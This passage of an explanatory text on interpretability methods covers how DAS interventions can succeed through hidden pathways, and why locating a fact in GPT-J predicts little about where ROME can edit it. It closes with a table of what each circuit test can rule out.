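Using DAS to search for the best intervention made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with pathways of the more visible kind present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. DAS is optimised to produce the expected answer by any route. On the verb task in GPT-2, the share was at most about 7%, perhaps because the natural signal was stronger. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%, and the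 search still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Liu and Chen therefore applied the downstream test to the original models and counted the successes with a reliance above 1. With standard interventions, these were at most 0.8% of successes on any task in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and there were none in Qwen.

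Liu and Chen found possible cases only with a more artificial search. They retrained DAS without letting it use the direction it had found before or the directions in which activations varied most. If those directions contain the model's real signal, any success should come from somewhere else. With only the single most variable direction excluded, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B exceeded the threshold. In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task (about 32%) did, and excluding four directions gave a similar 47 of 155. All these cases occurred when they intervened at the last token.

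The Qwen cases are only candidate examples, because restricting later neurons can itself trigger compensation, which makes the reliance score less accurate. Still, researchers should inspect such successes before using them as evidence of a mechanism.

The low figures for standard interventions suggest that ordinary swaps on these tasks do not depend on neurons with abnormal activity, but they might still depend on abnormal combinations of activity. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

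### Locating a fact and editing it

Another way to check a claim about a component is to change its weights permanently. If a layer stores a fact, one might expect that layer to be the best place to rewrite it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used a form of swap. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measured how much of the lost probability returned. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which slightly changes the output weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

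The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the results of the localisation experiment raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, facts with stronger localisation were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

This comparison is limited because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for localisation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and localisation never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Locating facts by zeroing activations led to the same conclusion, so the problem is not confined to swapping activations.

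Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. An edit to one layer might then override what the others contribute. They conclude that where a fact is stored and where it can be edited are different questions, and that the localisation results may still be correct.

Makelov and colleagues later showed that a ROME edit has approximately the same effect as an intervention along one direction in an MLP block. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect by itself, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route through a block that did not store the fact. This would explain why edits work in so many layers, and it makes a successful edit poor evidence that the edited component was part of the original mechanism.

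### What each test can rule out

No single test excludes every kind of bottleneck, and some of them only check the results of others.

| Test | What it can help rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the component on several tasks | A shared resource | The comparison tasks may be too few or too different from the target task |
| Swapping its output with a matched input | A standing condition | The donor may not differ in the relevant feature, and a component that only relays the answer can pass |
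| Keeping only the proposed circuit | A bottleneck that someone has mistaken for the whole mechanism | Zeros remove opposition to the answer, and several different sets may be sufficient |
| Minimality, with averages or resampled values elsewhere | A standing condition | A pass-through can be indispensable to the circuit |
| Completeness and co-ablation | No bottleneck directly, but they can reveal missing working parts | A component may start to contribute only after the damage |
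| Causal scrubbing | A standing condition, and a pass-through if the hypothesis excludes the parts that feed it | Vague hypotheses pass easily, and errors can cancel |
| Predicting a particular wrong answer | A standing condition, or a pass-through for the finished answer | The swap may use a hidden pathway, and a component with part of the signal may fail |
| Restricting later neurons to their normal range | No bottleneck, but it can reveal that a swap used a hidden pathway | Each neuron may be normal while the combination is not |
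| Editing the component's weights | No bottleneck | The edit may create a new route |
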